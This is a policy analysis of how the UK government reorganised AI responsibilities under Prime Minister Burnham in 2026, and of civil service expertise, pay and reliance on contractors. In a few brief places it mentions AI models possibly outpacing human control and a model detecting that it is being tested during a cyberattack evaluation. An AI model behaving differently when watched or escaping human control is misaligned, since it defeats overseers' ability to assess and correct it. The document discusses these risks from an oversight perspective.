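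Burnham split the duties of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) three ways, according to a UK government fact sheet. Press accounts two days earlier had described a merger. Raconteur, for instance, reported that the business department was absorbing DSIT's duties.

The centre of government took over AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It contains No 10, a new Manchester branch called No 10 North, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the prime minister and Cabinet.

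Responsibility for science moved to the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The department also took over the Cabinet Office's Investment Security Unit, which examines foreign takeovers of British companies, including some that make AI, for risks to national security.

The culture department took over online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's websites and online services. It also got the word "digital" back in its name. Ball (2026) points out in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that this puts Ofcom, which previously answered to two departments, under one.

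Official documents differ on where the institute sits. The fact sheet and Narayan's official profile place it in the Cabinet Office, while *AI to power change at the heart of government*, a press release of 24 July, places it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The difference probably matters little to the institute's work, since the two offices overlap, but it suggests that the government was still settling the details after announcing the change.

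Some of this work had moved twice before. In February 2023 Sunak abolished two departments and created three, including DSIT, which took science from the business department and digital policy from the culture department. In 2024 Labour moved the Government Digital Service and the government's AI incubator, a team that builds AI tools for public services, from the Cabinet Office into DSIT. The table shows which department held the main areas of work after each change.

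| Work | After February 2023 | After July 2024 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | DSIT (from its founding) | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Government Digital Service | Cabinet Office | DSIT | Culture department |
| Online safety | DSIT | DSIT | Culture department |
| Science and research funding | DSIT | DSIT | BIST |

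Public sector AI adoption left the Cabinet Office and returned within about two years, and the Government Digital Service moved to its third department in the same period. Each prime minister had a reasonable argument for his changes. Sunak wanted a separate department to represent technology, Starmer wanted one digital centre for the whole of government, and Burnham wanted AI strategy close to him. But officials find it harder to finish a project when prime ministers keep moving them for new reasons.

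### The taskforce and Narayan's joint post

Burnham's main new body for AI is a taskforce. The government modelled it on the pandemic's Vaccines Taskforce because that had an empowered team and clear accountability to the prime minister. Accountability looks less clear in the AI taskforce. According to the July press release, Narayan leads it, while Vallance chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. The taskforce itself reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet secretary and most senior civil servant, and it sits with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. Its task is also broader, since it has to transform public services and spread prosperity across the country, while the Vaccines Taskforce had one product to deliver.

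That announcement contains little about safety, and its one sentence on the AI Security Institute is about where the institute would go. Burnham brought AI to the centre of government mainly to use it, and the arrangement only later became important for controlling AI.

Narayan holds his post jointly in two departments. *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, his official profile, divides the work as follows:

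- Cabinet Office: AI strategy, the taskforce, the AI Security Institute, public sector adoption, and an AI Economics Institute shared with the Treasury.
- BIST: AI policy, adoption in the wider economy, data infrastructure, zones for building data centres, computing for researchers, AI for science, robotics, semiconductors and the state's Sovereign AI programme.

Ball doubted in July whether the minister nominally in charge of AI would really oversee much of it. The list removes part of that doubt, since nearly everything with "AI" in its name is on it. But AI strategy and AI policy are in different departments, and the boundary between them isn't obvious. Narayan is responsible for getting public bodies to adopt AI, while the incubator that builds tools for them belongs to the culture department under Lisa Nandy. Narayan has also lost online safety, so another minister leads on much of what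 chatbots say to children.

Narayan's rank is a further difficulty, because he attends Cabinet as a minister of state and not as a full member. The technology secretary was a full member, and Kyle and Kendall had increasingly concentrated on AI and the harms of social media, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). So AI was already represented in Cabinet before July 2026. Narayan covers almost only AI, but he has less authority than they did. If he disagrees with Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, he is arguing with the head of one of his own departments.

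### The dispute over abolishing DSIT

Heloise Dunlop called the abolition of DSIT a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government. Dunlop argued that DSIT had been a rare example of a well-planned reorganisation. It could consider AI alongside other new technologies and the government's own digital services, and it had just recovered from the disruption of its creation when Burnham broke it up. Dunlop added that if Burnham thought the department ineffective, he could have given it more backing.

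The direct costs are fairly small. The Institute for Government estimates that setting up a new policy department costs about £15 million on average, compared with DSIT's budget of £13.9 billion. The largest known cost was about £170 million, for creating the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001, and most of it came from raising some staff's pay to match that of their colleagues.

Lost time can cost much more. A senior official who helped create a business department in 2016 thought the department took around two years to work properly as one organisation. Technology secretaries have averaged 14 months in post, so few would have stayed that long.

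Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, said that reorganisations "basically distract departments for a year". According to Raconteur, he also warned that civil servants leave when governments move them around at random. Clifford objected that senior science and technology officials would spend their energy on the reorganisation at a critical moment for the economy and national security. Both men had helped build Britain's AI policy under Sunak, so they knew DSIT well and had reasons to be attached to it. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball he had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

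The record since July is mixed. In September the institute was already testing OpenAI's newest model and negotiating over Anthropic's, so the move did not stop its main work. Moving as a single team probably helped. Officials whose colleagues went to three different departments probably had a harder time. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* reported a concern that ministers would struggle to learn the brief while the officials who knew it were changing departments.

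The cost of the change may never be known. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, has found that departments generally do not track the costs and benefits of reorganisations. When it examined the 2020 merger of the Foreign Office with the international development department, it found that the programme's scope and timetable were too ambitious and that managers had to cut it back before they made progress. In its wider work on public services, it often found no direct link between changing a structure and delivering a better service.

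DSIT also had faults of its own. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government whom Ball quotes, listed low morale, constant restructuring, slow progress and too much deference to American technology companies. By budget, it was mainly a science department. In 2025–26 about £8.8 billion went to UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, and £2.7 billion to European Union programmes. Together these made up more than four fifths of the total, while the AI Security Institute's £66 million was about 0.5 per cent.

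There is a decent case for moving science to the business department. Hillman (2026), in *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster*, recalls that this arrangement worked fairly well from 2009 to 2023, and that being part of a large department gave science more influence in Cabinet. Greg Clark, a former business secretary, welcomed the reunion because he thought government had too many silos. DSIT's budget was also much larger than the business department's £4 billion or so, so combining them gives ministers more to spend on industrial strategy, if they can resist cutting long-term research to pay for this year's priorities. Hillman, a former special adviser, thinks the people in charge matter more than the structure, and asks whether they understand the brief and have influence with No 10 and the Treasury.

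For AI, the government's main argument was about being close to power. Baroness Smith, the leader of the Lords, told peers that advances on this scale needed "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre", according to Computer Weekly. The history of the Government Digital Service gives this argument some support. Ball notes that the service did well in its early years partly because the Cabinet Office could force reluctant departments to cooperate. Dunlop draws the opposite lesson from the same body, which struggled to transform government digitally from the Cabinet Office. A central position seems to help a team much more while it has a prime minister's attention.

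Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group, called the abolition "clearly a bad thing" in City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*, but added that if anyone in Cabinet could make up for it, it would be Narayan. This is probably the fairest short verdict. Burnham did not need to break up DSIT to get the benefit he wanted for AI. He could have moved the institute and promoted Narayan while leaving the rest of the department alone. Leung had reported directly to Starmer while the institute was still in DSIT.

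An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia offered a less flattering explanation, that Burnham split the department because Nandy and Reynolds both wanted a share. This is an interpretation of private conversations and may be wrong, but the Institute for Government lists pleasing colleagues among the usual reasons for reorganising departments. In 2010 the Institute proposed separating such changes from reshuffles and requiring Parliament's approval for large ones. Either rule would have forced Burnham to explain the split before he made it.

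### A call for one person in charge

In October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, an independent advisory body, asked the government to appoint a single lead to coordinate policy on AI sovereignty. The council used "sovereignty" to mean, roughly, Britain's ability to shape AI and keep using it without depending entirely on foreign companies. It warned that the country might otherwise become a "high-value AI customer", according to Cyprus Mail.

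The council sent this advice to Narayan, who had been AI minister in Cabinet for about three months. His portfolio includes most of the relevant policy areas, including data infrastructure, semiconductors and the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies, so he might reasonably have thought he was already the lead. But Raconteur described the fund's governance as split between BIST and the Cabinet Office. The council also wanted trials of AI in health, education and national security, which are the responsibility of secretaries of state who outrank him.

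Besides a new title, then, a single lead would need either the authority to settle disputes between departments or regular access to the one person who has that authority.

The council also recommended that Britain keep its access to the world's best AI systems and explore a publicly governed model of its own for researchers, start-ups and public services. These aims compete for money and computing power, and different departments will favour different ones, so someone has to choose between them.

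### What Burnham learned between July and November

Burnham came to office with other priorities, chiefly the cost of living, regional devolution and social care, and had said little about AI. He told the Liaison Committee that he had to be persuaded to put an AI minister in Cabinet. That was an unusually frank admission for a prime minister, and it makes his first four months a good example of how a senior politician learns about AI.

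By September he had promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The government had not yet decided on new rules at home. When Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, wrote to ask about regulation, Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and enclosed his own newspaper article setting out the government's approach.

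Burnham seems to have learned a good deal while preparing for the G20. In the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he told MPs that during the preparations he had heard comments "from various quarters" that pointed towards a change in the government's position. On Saturday 28 November, the day after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, he asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research and what governments should do. The institute's warning arrived on the Sunday, and he appeared before the committee on the Monday.

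Byrne asked Burnham there whether the companies would accept his principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that people in the laboratories had told him intervention was needed. "Even they are becoming worried", he said, according to the transcript Byrne published that evening (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

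Three years earlier, Sunak had also learned of the danger from the heads of AI companies. Burnham still relied partly on them, but he could compare what they told him with a written judgement from the state's own scientists. This is a gain in capacity because companies have their own reasons to call their products powerful, and a prime minister has better grounds for acting on a warning if scientists who don't sell those products give it too.

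Some commentators thought Burnham had been slow to focus on AI. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, wrote that it took the cyberattack and the institute's letter to get him "truly exercised" about it, and that the delay reflected poorly on him. The Financial Times said AI had been "largely peripheral" to him in July and that his learning curve since then had been steep.

The criticism is partly fair. The institute had published its trends report and its results on Claude Mythos Preview before Burnham took office, so the evidence on hacking was available to him in July. But he made his G20 promise more than two months before the attack, so he had evidently begun to change his mind before it. The evidence on self-improvement was also newer than the evidence on hacking. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham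 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Just over four months is a short time for a busy prime minister to master a difficult subject, but it is nearly a third of the average technology secretary's time in office. A minister who learned at the same speed would spend much of the job catching up. Burnham also relied heavily on Narayan to learn the subject, and credited him with raising everyone's understanding. If Narayan had left with Kendall in July, the people around the Cabinet table would probably have known much less in November.

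Narayan has sounded more alarmed in public than ministers usually do. Asked on 2 December about the possibility of human extinction, he said he was "incredibly worried about it", according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. He added that in the long run Britain could reduce such risks only by building the technology at home, according to its own values. These views are compatible, but his job also requires him to promote the industry whose risks he wants to limit, and he may not always be able to do both.

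### The Cabinet committee and the Manchester Compact

Burnham will chair the AI committee he announced at the hearing. It is a Cabinet committee, a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government as if the full Cabinet had made them. According to 10 Downing Street, it must pursue the benefits of AI as well as manage its dangers.

The committee could solve some of the problems the July reorganisation caused. Narayan can't give orders to Reynolds or Nandy, but in the committee he can argue with them in front of the prime minister, who can. This comes close to the single lead that the Council for Science and Technology wanted, with the prime minister in that role. But because he has to chair it, the committee may rarely meet once another crisis takes up his time, and his successor could abolish it as easily as he created it.

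Burnham's international plan is for the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit he will host in November 2027. He gave MPs four principles to start the discussion:

- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent verification: outside experts check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies.
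- AI for good: developers aim for public benefit and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Byrne said the principles echoed a report his committee had published about a fortnight earlier. The principles on transparency and verification are the most useful, because a government can check whether a company has reported an incident or let an inspector in. Control is harder to check, since the institute had just told Burnham that no known method fully ensures that models behave as intended. A company could accept that principle in good faith and still be unable to meet it. The last principle might cause trouble with makers of open models, who cannot choose who downloads their models.

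The main obstacle is the United States. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that America already has one, according to WSOC-TV. Burnham tried to use this at the hearing by calling his principles the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" and crediting the word to Trump. But most of the companies the compact is meant to restrain are American, so an agreement without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over them. G20 declarations also do not bind the countries that sign them.

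The timetable is also awkward. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit in November 2027 to act. Britain takes over the presidency at the G20 meeting in Miami, where the institute's promised standards would at least give other governments something definite to accept or reject. By the Manchester summit, Burnham will have been prime minister for almost sixteen months. Narayan, if he is still in post, will have been a minister for AI for more than two years, longer than anyone else has held the job.

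## The civil service: technical skills, pay, turnover and reliance on outside suppliers

Civil servants keep their posts when a government falls, but many change subject every few years, so they provide less of the continuity that AI ministers lack than they should. Only about one in twenty civil servants works in a digital or data role. Most of those who advise ministers are generalists, recruited and promoted for broad administrative skill rather than training in a subject.

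### The generalist tradition

The preference for generalists goes back to 1854, when Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan reported on a civil service where many people owed their jobs to patronage. They proposed competitive examinations, promotion on merit, and the separation of routine clerical work from the intellectual work of advising ministers. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* quotes their call for permanent officials who could "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" ministers. The examinations that followed tested general education, on the theory that a young man who had mastered Greek or mathematics could learn the work of any department.

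In 1968 a committee under Lord Fulton criticised the civil service for following a "philosophy of the amateur". It found that administrators moved too often between unrelated jobs, while scientists and engineers had too little authority. The government rejected Fulton's proposal that recruiters should prefer graduates with relevant degrees, but accepted his proposal for a college to train officials, which opened in 1970. Ministers closed the college's successor in 2012. Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet secretary, now promises a new National School for Government that will teach digital and analytical skills, according to Civil Service World's *‘Make it happen, make it better, make it count’*.

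Generalists have always had defenders, including one member of the Fulton committee who thought the criticism unfair. These defenders argue that ministers seldom face a purely technical question, and that a good generalist can weigh evidence from several subjects and call in specialists when necessary. In the dispute over whether the AI Security Institute could test new American models before release, for example, the institute could tell ministers what they would lose without access, but securing it was mostly a matter of diplomacy.

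This defence depends on generalists knowing when to call a specialist and being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Relations between the two groups give some reason to doubt this. DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025), which drew on a survey of more than 500 public sector leaders, reported that policy and digital staff did not understand each other's work and rarely formed real joint teams. One Home Office respondent said that policy teams saw digital colleagues as "stakeholders to manage". On AI, a generalist may also have to question company staff who know far more about the subject and have a product to sell.

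### Why officials keep moving

The selection system has continued to favour general qualities. Departments have scored applicants against "success profiles", which include behaviours such as "Delivering at Pace" and "Seeing the Big Picture". An official who has spent a year on flood defences can probably demonstrate these as well as one who has spent ten years on AI. *Civil service recruitment* (Markson, 2026) reported in July that Romeo would replace the profiles with a model that puts more emphasis on skills and expertise. She also announced a rapid review of the Fast Stream, the graduate scheme that moves recruits through a series of postings.

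Pay gives officials another reason to move. In the 2010s, departments stopped raising salaries automatically with time served, and each department sets its own pay for grades below the senior ones. According to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), many officials feel they must change jobs to win promotion or even to get a pay rise. Someone who has become useful on AI policy after two years therefore has good reason to apply for a better-paid post in transport.

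The civil service had the equivalent of 520,440 full-time staff in the third quarter of 2025, 35 per cent more than at its low point in 2016. More than half work in operational delivery, which includes running prisons and paying benefits. The policy profession makes up only 6.9 per cent of all civil servants but 26 per cent of senior ones.

Turnover, the share of staff who leave the civil service or move to another department in a year, fell from 12.7 per cent in 2023–24 to 8.9 per cent in 2024–25. The Institute for Government warns against assuming that this solves the problem. Most of the fall came from fewer moves between departments, probably because of recruitment freezes, and moves may rise again when the freezes end. The figure is also a poor measure of how quickly government loses experience of AI, because it leaves out moves within a department. An official who left AI policy for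 space policy inside DSIT would not have counted.

Turnover among senior digital staff was high. The Government Digital Service had seven heads in ten years. In December 2025 DSIT's directors general for AI and for digital technology both held their posts temporarily. The interim government chief digital officer had left, and the department's permanent secretary had taken on the job as well as his own.

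The civil service already has two partial remedies for turnover. The Foreign Office sets a minimum length of stay for some posts, which may help explain why its turnover is among the lowest in government. The digital profession lets high performers earn more without changing jobs. Extending both to AI policy would cost little compared with training a replacement every two years.

### A shortage of specialists

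According to official figures, between 5 and 6 per cent of civil servants work in digital and data roles, depending on which organisations are counted. Whitehall Monitor gives 5.3 per cent, or nearly 28,000 people. The previous government aimed for 6 per cent by 2025, and Keir Starmer set a target of 10 per cent by 2030.

Starmer's target is more realistic than it looks. The digital profession grew by 13.5 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and five more years at that rate would bring it to almost exactly 10 per cent of the civil service, if the civil service stayed the same size. But some past growth in the professions probably came from better record-keeping. The government would also need to find about 24,000 more people, and TechTrack, its digital apprenticeship scheme, aims to have 2,000 apprentices by 2030.

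The mix of skills is also a problem. DSIT's review found roughly two technical staff, such as software developers, for every non-technical one in the digital workforce, compared with four to one in successful private companies. In early 2024, only 6 per cent of the 2,275 staff in DSIT's own core department were in the digital profession, while 44 per cent were in the policy profession. The Government Digital Service later brought about 930 people into DSIT, but they have since moved to the culture department.

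Departments struggle to hire the specialists they want. According to DSIT, half of the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, up from 22 per cent in 2019. At that rate, a department that wants an AI specialist this year has perhaps an even chance of getting one at the first attempt. A department can advertise again or bring in a contractor after a failed campaign, so the failure rate does not show how many posts were left empty.

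In the most recent official account, a letter of 14 July 2026 published on the UK Parliament site, Emran Mian, then permanent secretary of DSIT, told the Public Accounts Committee that the digital share of the workforce was still about 5 per cent and that the government lacked "clear AI demand forecasts". The government was therefore planning to double its digital workforce without knowing how many recruits would need to understand AI. Mian promised a digital workforce strategy by the third quarter, which in the government's financial year ends on 31 December. Burnham abolished DSIT six days after Mian signed the letter.

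The government first promised a broader workforce plan for summer 2025, then for the end of that year, then for the first half of 2026. In the spring the Institute for Government noted the plan's "continued absence" when it advised Romeo on what to do first.

Ministers want to spend less on administration, and the Institute for Government estimates that meeting the government's savings targets would mean losing between 29,000 and 40,000 staff by 2029–30. The Cabinet Office, now responsible for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, had planned to lose 1,200 people by 2026–27. A smaller civil service would make the 10 per cent target easier to reach, but voluntary exit schemes tend to attract people who can easily find work elsewhere, probably including good engineers.

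### Three salaries for a machine-learning engineer

The review found that cyber security specialists in the civil service earned about £23,000, or 35 per cent, less than their private sector peers, and technical architects about £30,000 less. The gap for software developers was only £5,000, or 10 per cent. The review covered ordinary digital roles and did not list machine-learning engineers separately, but recent job advertisements indicate what they could earn.

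An experienced engineer in London might be choosing between three employers. The Ministry of Justice advertised five posts in its AI unit at Grade 6, just below the senior civil service, with a closing date in September 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* lists salaries for five technical levels, and the top three are the fairest comparison. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, which was online in January 2026, advertises a job helping to train the company's main models.

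| Employer | Advertised salary |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Justice, Grade 6 | £75,674 to £85,257 |
| AI Security Institute, levels 5 to 7 | £105,000 to £145,000 |
| Anthropic, research engineer | £250,000 to £435,000, plus shares |

Anthropic's lowest salary is nearly three times the ministry's maximum and £105,000 more than the institute's. A later advertisement for a London research engineer, Built In's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, offered up to £630,000. A civil service pension narrows the gap a little, as the institute contributes 28.97 per cent of basic pay, or about £21,600 a year at its top level.

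The jobs differ in more than pay. Anthropic's engineer may have to work evenings and weekends during a launch, while the ministry's would work on AI for the justice system. The government needs people who understand training well enough to notice when a company's account of it doesn't make sense. It does not need to outbid Anthropic for people who train models, and the institute has hired some people with the understanding it needs for much less than Anthropic pays.

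Ordinary departments are in a worse position because they compete with the institute as well as with industry. Basic pay at the institute's top level is £74,605, slightly below the ministry's starting salary in London. But the institute also pays a technical allowance, outside the usual pay framework for digital staff, that nearly doubles that basic pay.

Senior policy officials have done badly on pay too. Despite recent rises, senior civil servants earned 24 per cent less in real terms in 2025 than in 2010, and the independent body that reviews their salaries has called the system "broken". An official who leads on AI regulation and understands the industry could earn much more in a technology company's government affairs team.

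### Paying outsiders for skills the state lacks

Limits on permanent staff have pushed departments towards contractors, who cost more. DSIT's review put the average annual cost of a digital contractor at £182,000, compared with £61,000 for a permanent employee. The contractor figure is about what the institute's best-paid engineer would cost, including pension contributions and payroll tax. Managers often find it easier to get money for a contractor than permission to create a post. When the contract ends, the contractor's knowledge of the work leaves the department too.

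Digital spending across the public sector, including the NHS, councils and the police, was about £26 billion in 2023. Of this, 55 per cent went to contractors, IT consultants and companies that run systems for the state, and less than 20 per cent went to permanent staff. The government has cut general consultancy spending from £1.7 billion in 2021–22 to £1.1 billion in 2024–25, but most of that fall came in the health department as pandemic work moved elsewhere. The fall does not show that departments have replaced their digital suppliers.

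Buying from outside is sensible when a department needs a skill briefly or can judge the work it is paying for. Only 28 per cent of the leaders in DSIT's survey thought they had enough in-house staff to monitor suppliers' performance. In 2023, departments spent over 50 per cent more with managed service providers than the contracts were worth, partly because they changed their requirements. If departments struggle to supervise companies that run payroll systems or data centres, they will probably find it much harder to supervise frontier AI developers.

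Departments outsourced much of their older IT, and some now rely on the only suppliers who can maintain the ageing systems, at rising cost. The Institute for Government fears that departments will add AI to the poor data in those systems and become even more dependent. Dependence on suppliers for AI has already begun on a small scale. The environment department had no standing AI team when DSIT surveyed it, so it outsourced development and then struggled to use the results.

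By contrast, the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency moved most of its digital work in-house from 2015 and trained its own staff through apprenticeships, professional certificates and degrees. All its junior software engineers now come through these programmes. Other bodies may find its success hard to copy, because the agency has a stable task and is in Swansea, away from the fiercest competition for staff. But it shows that a public body can build technical skills if its leaders keep working at it for a decade.

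### Officials' own use of AI

Civil servants already use AI for much of the work that generalists have traditionally done. Redbox, a tool that government engineers built, summarises policy documents and had more than 1,000 users in the Cabinet Office and DSIT by early 2025. Consult sorts responses to public consultations, and Parlex helps officials plan a bill's passage through Parliament. By May 2025, 70 per cent of eligible government communications staff had adopted Assist, which writes first drafts.

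In *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation, Dunn (2026) reported that an Act of Parliament contained text from a large language model. One official told Dunn that when officials read that the United Arab Emirates planned to be the first country to use AI to write laws, they were tempted to say that Britain had already done so. The Treasury also used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the 2025 Spending Review.

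Dunn sees this as a quiet handover of control to software built mainly abroad. The article draws on dozens of interviews, mostly with people who asked not to be named. "Handover" is probably too strong a word for its examples, since ministers still settled the Spending Review and both Houses could have amended the machine-written text like any other. The more realistic danger is that a summary leaves out the best argument for a department's bid and nobody reads the original. The Institute for Government similarly argues that when a model drafts policy advice, the draft can favour some political principles over others without this being apparent, so a minister may choose between options that already reflect someone else's priorities.

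The evidence that AI makes officials more productive is mixed. In a cross-government trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, 72 per cent of users said it made them more productive. The business department's own evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved led to higher productivity. The Institute for Government warns against relying on people's own estimates, citing a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers took longer with AI but believed they had been faster. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at estimating how much time they save.

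The effect on expertise could matter more in the long run. The Institute for Government argues that AI makes an official's knowledge of a subject both more valuable and harder to acquire. Officials need that knowledge to spot plausible mistakes in a model's answer, but junior officials used to gain it by reading and summarising evidence, which they can now leave to the model. The Institute suggests reserving some basic tasks for junior staff, or having senior officials train them more directly, as partners do in good law firms. It also noted that the models of early 2025 were weak on fast-moving subjects such as AI policy. Current models are much better at finding recent information, so officials will be more tempted to rely on them and may have fewer chances to notice when they are wrong.

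### Using AI and overseeing it

Officials who use AI every day learn some things that help them govern it, and a civil service that never used it would regulate it badly. An official who has caught a model inventing a source is less likely to believe a supplier's claims about accuracy, and one who has bought an AI system knows which questions suppliers avoid.

Officials who use an approved tool to summarise documents see how a model behaves when the task is harmless and nobody is attacking it. Overseeing frontier AI mostly involves other conditions, and requires skills that a course in writing prompts does not teach. If the AI Security Institute reported that a new model could carry out a long attack on a corporate network, a policy official would need to ask how many attempts the model had, how much computing power it used, whether it could detect that it was being tested, and whether the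 company's safeguards were switched on. The official would then have to work out what ministers could ask of the company and whether another government might object.

The government also needs very different numbers of people with each of the two skills. Nearly every civil servant will need to use AI competently, but overseeing the few companies that make frontier models probably takes no more than a few hundred specialists and policy officials, if they stay long enough to become good at it. The 10 per cent target is therefore a poor measure of whether Britain can govern frontier AI. The government could meet it entirely with people who build websites, and it could still have an excellent team on frontier risks if it fell far short of the target.

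Heavy use of AI could also make officials more reluctant to restrict the companies that supply it. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the incentives exist. One adviser told Dunn that AI's advocates in government were more deeply motivated than the average civil servant and "a higher calibre of official". If enthusiasm for AI helps an official's career, fewer ambitious people will argue for limits on it. A department that has rebuilt its work around one company's model will also hesitate to support a rule that might make the company withdraw it.

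The supply of models can also fail for other reasons, as it did when the United States temporarily banned foreign users from two Anthropic models. Tools like Redbox offer some protection, because engineers who control the software around a model should be able to replace the model more easily.

### Training, fellowships and a chief AI officer

Most of the government's remedies involve teaching officials to use AI. In January 2026 it appointed Kalbir Sohi as its first chief AI officer, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government appoints first chief AI officer* (2026). Sohi had been a product director at Spotify and held senior roles at Facebook and HM Revenue and Customs. His job is to oversee the Government Digital Service's AI teams and to test AI tools and spread them across government, but it does not include deciding what companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI may release.

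Imperial College London runs a fellowship that took 20 senior officials in 2025. Over nine months they worked on projects with academic mentors and met four times in person. The Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* lists their subjects, which included AI's effect on the civil service workforce and the use of language models to summarise evidence. One project, on whether AI is explainable enough for safety-critical uses, was fairly closely related to oversight. Visiting experts told the fellows to measure performance before introducing an AI tool so that they could tell whether it had helped. Imperial's account includes no comparable measurement of the fellowship itself, though one mentor described learning a good deal from the officials. Twenty people a year is also probably too few to make much difference unless they return to posts where they can use what they have learned.

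Meta gave the Alan Turing Institute $1 million for another fellowship, which places AI specialists in government for a year to build open-source tools for public services. The state gets skilled people whom it would struggle to hire, and open-source tools make it less dependent on any one supplier. But Meta also makes AI models and has an interest in how Britain regulates them. The sum is small for both Meta and the government, so ministers could easily have avoided this possible conflict of interest by paying for the scheme themselves.

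Get Tech Certified, one of the programmes in Mian's letter, raises a similar question because technology vendors lead the free training it offers to all civil servants. Vendors know their products well but have no reason to teach officials how to manage without them. Other plans in the letter look more promising for building independent skills. They include intensive courses to retrain existing officials as data scientists, a pilot to bring experienced software developers back to work after a long break, and changes to digital pay by early 2027. Mian said the government would measure recruitment, retention and its reliance on temporary staff, which should show whether these plans are working.

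Senior officials are the furthest behind on digital skills. About 20 per cent had confirmed that they met the government's standard by the time of DSIT's review, against an earlier target of 90 per cent. The standard covers topics such as cloud computing and modern project management, so an official could meet it and still know almost nothing about frontier AI.

### The Romeo review

Romeo's review of the civil service could address several of these problems together. Starmer commissioned it in June 2026, and *Cab sec review of civil service set to report findings* (Markson, 2026) gave early 2027 as the date for its findings. The terms of reference, published three weeks later, give the date as "before summer 2027" (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office sets out terms of reference for civil service review*). The review continued after Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister. By August, Burnham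 had agreed with Romeo that his plan to move power out of Whitehall would form a major part of the future civil service (Civil Service World, *Moves between central government and wider public sector ‘will become the norm’*).

The review covers pay, recruitment, performance and the legal basis of the civil service, so Romeo could recommend longer postings and better pay for specialists. Fulton's experience suggests that governments find it easier to open a college than to change whom they recruit and promote. Unlike Fulton, Romeo runs the organisation she is reviewing and has already begun to change how it recruits. This gives her an advantage, but it also makes her less independent. Any expensive pay proposal will still need the Treasury's support.

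Romeo's own objectives lean towards using AI. They require her to ensure that every department has an ambitious plan to adopt it, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK cabinet secretary responsibilities include developing ‘curious and engaged civil service’*. The review's terms of reference similarly treat AI and technology as "enablers of delivery and transformation". They also cover the civil service's "current and future capabilities", which could include the ability to oversee AI companies if she chooses to examine it.

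## How the competence of ministers and officials is assessed

Romeo's review will assess the civil service as a whole. Auditors, MPs, a think tank and the occasional public inquiry already assess parts of it. Senior officials also have performance reviews, but ministers have no formal appraisal. Nearly all of these assessments are made some time after the event and concern what a department spent or whether a service worked.

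A government that wants to control frontier AI needs people who can judge a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A company might argue that its model could not help anyone attack a power grid, either because it lacks the capability or because its safeguards would stop the attempt. None of the usual ways of assessing officials tests whether they could find a flaw in such an argument.

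### Auditors and the Public Accounts Committee

The National Audit Office (NAO), Parliament's independent auditor, gives an opinion on around 400 sets of accounts a year, according to its *Spending watchdog reports financial audit insights across government*. It also publishes value-for-money reports on what departments achieved with their money. The National Audit Act 1983 bars it from questioning the merits of a policy, so it could criticise ministers for wasting money on AI safety but not for failing to pass an AI law.

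Much of the National Audit Office's (NAO) recent work on AI has been about the use of AI. In October 2026 the NAO presented Justice Transcribe, a tool that writes notes of probation officers' meetings, as an example to other public bodies. The Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service estimate that the tool will save about 450,000 hours a year, according to the NAO's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*.

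That month the NAO also praised the Department for Work and Pensions, in *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, for having many of the building blocks of effective innovation. The cyberattack on the department came about five weeks later. The auditors had examined six innovations, not the department's defences, so the attack did not prove them wrong, but anyone who took their report as a verdict on the department's general competence with technology would have been misled.

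In a report of 18 November 2026, the NAO came closer to what matters for AI by examining whether expert warnings change decisions. It polled the government's risk professionals, and 58 per cent said colleagues usually brought them in too late to shape a decision. The NAO found little evidence that their advice had altered any major decision, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Watchdog Urges Government to Embed Risk Management into Decision Making* (2026). Risk professionals have some reason to think people should listen to them more, but the finding about major decisions doesn't rest only on their opinion.

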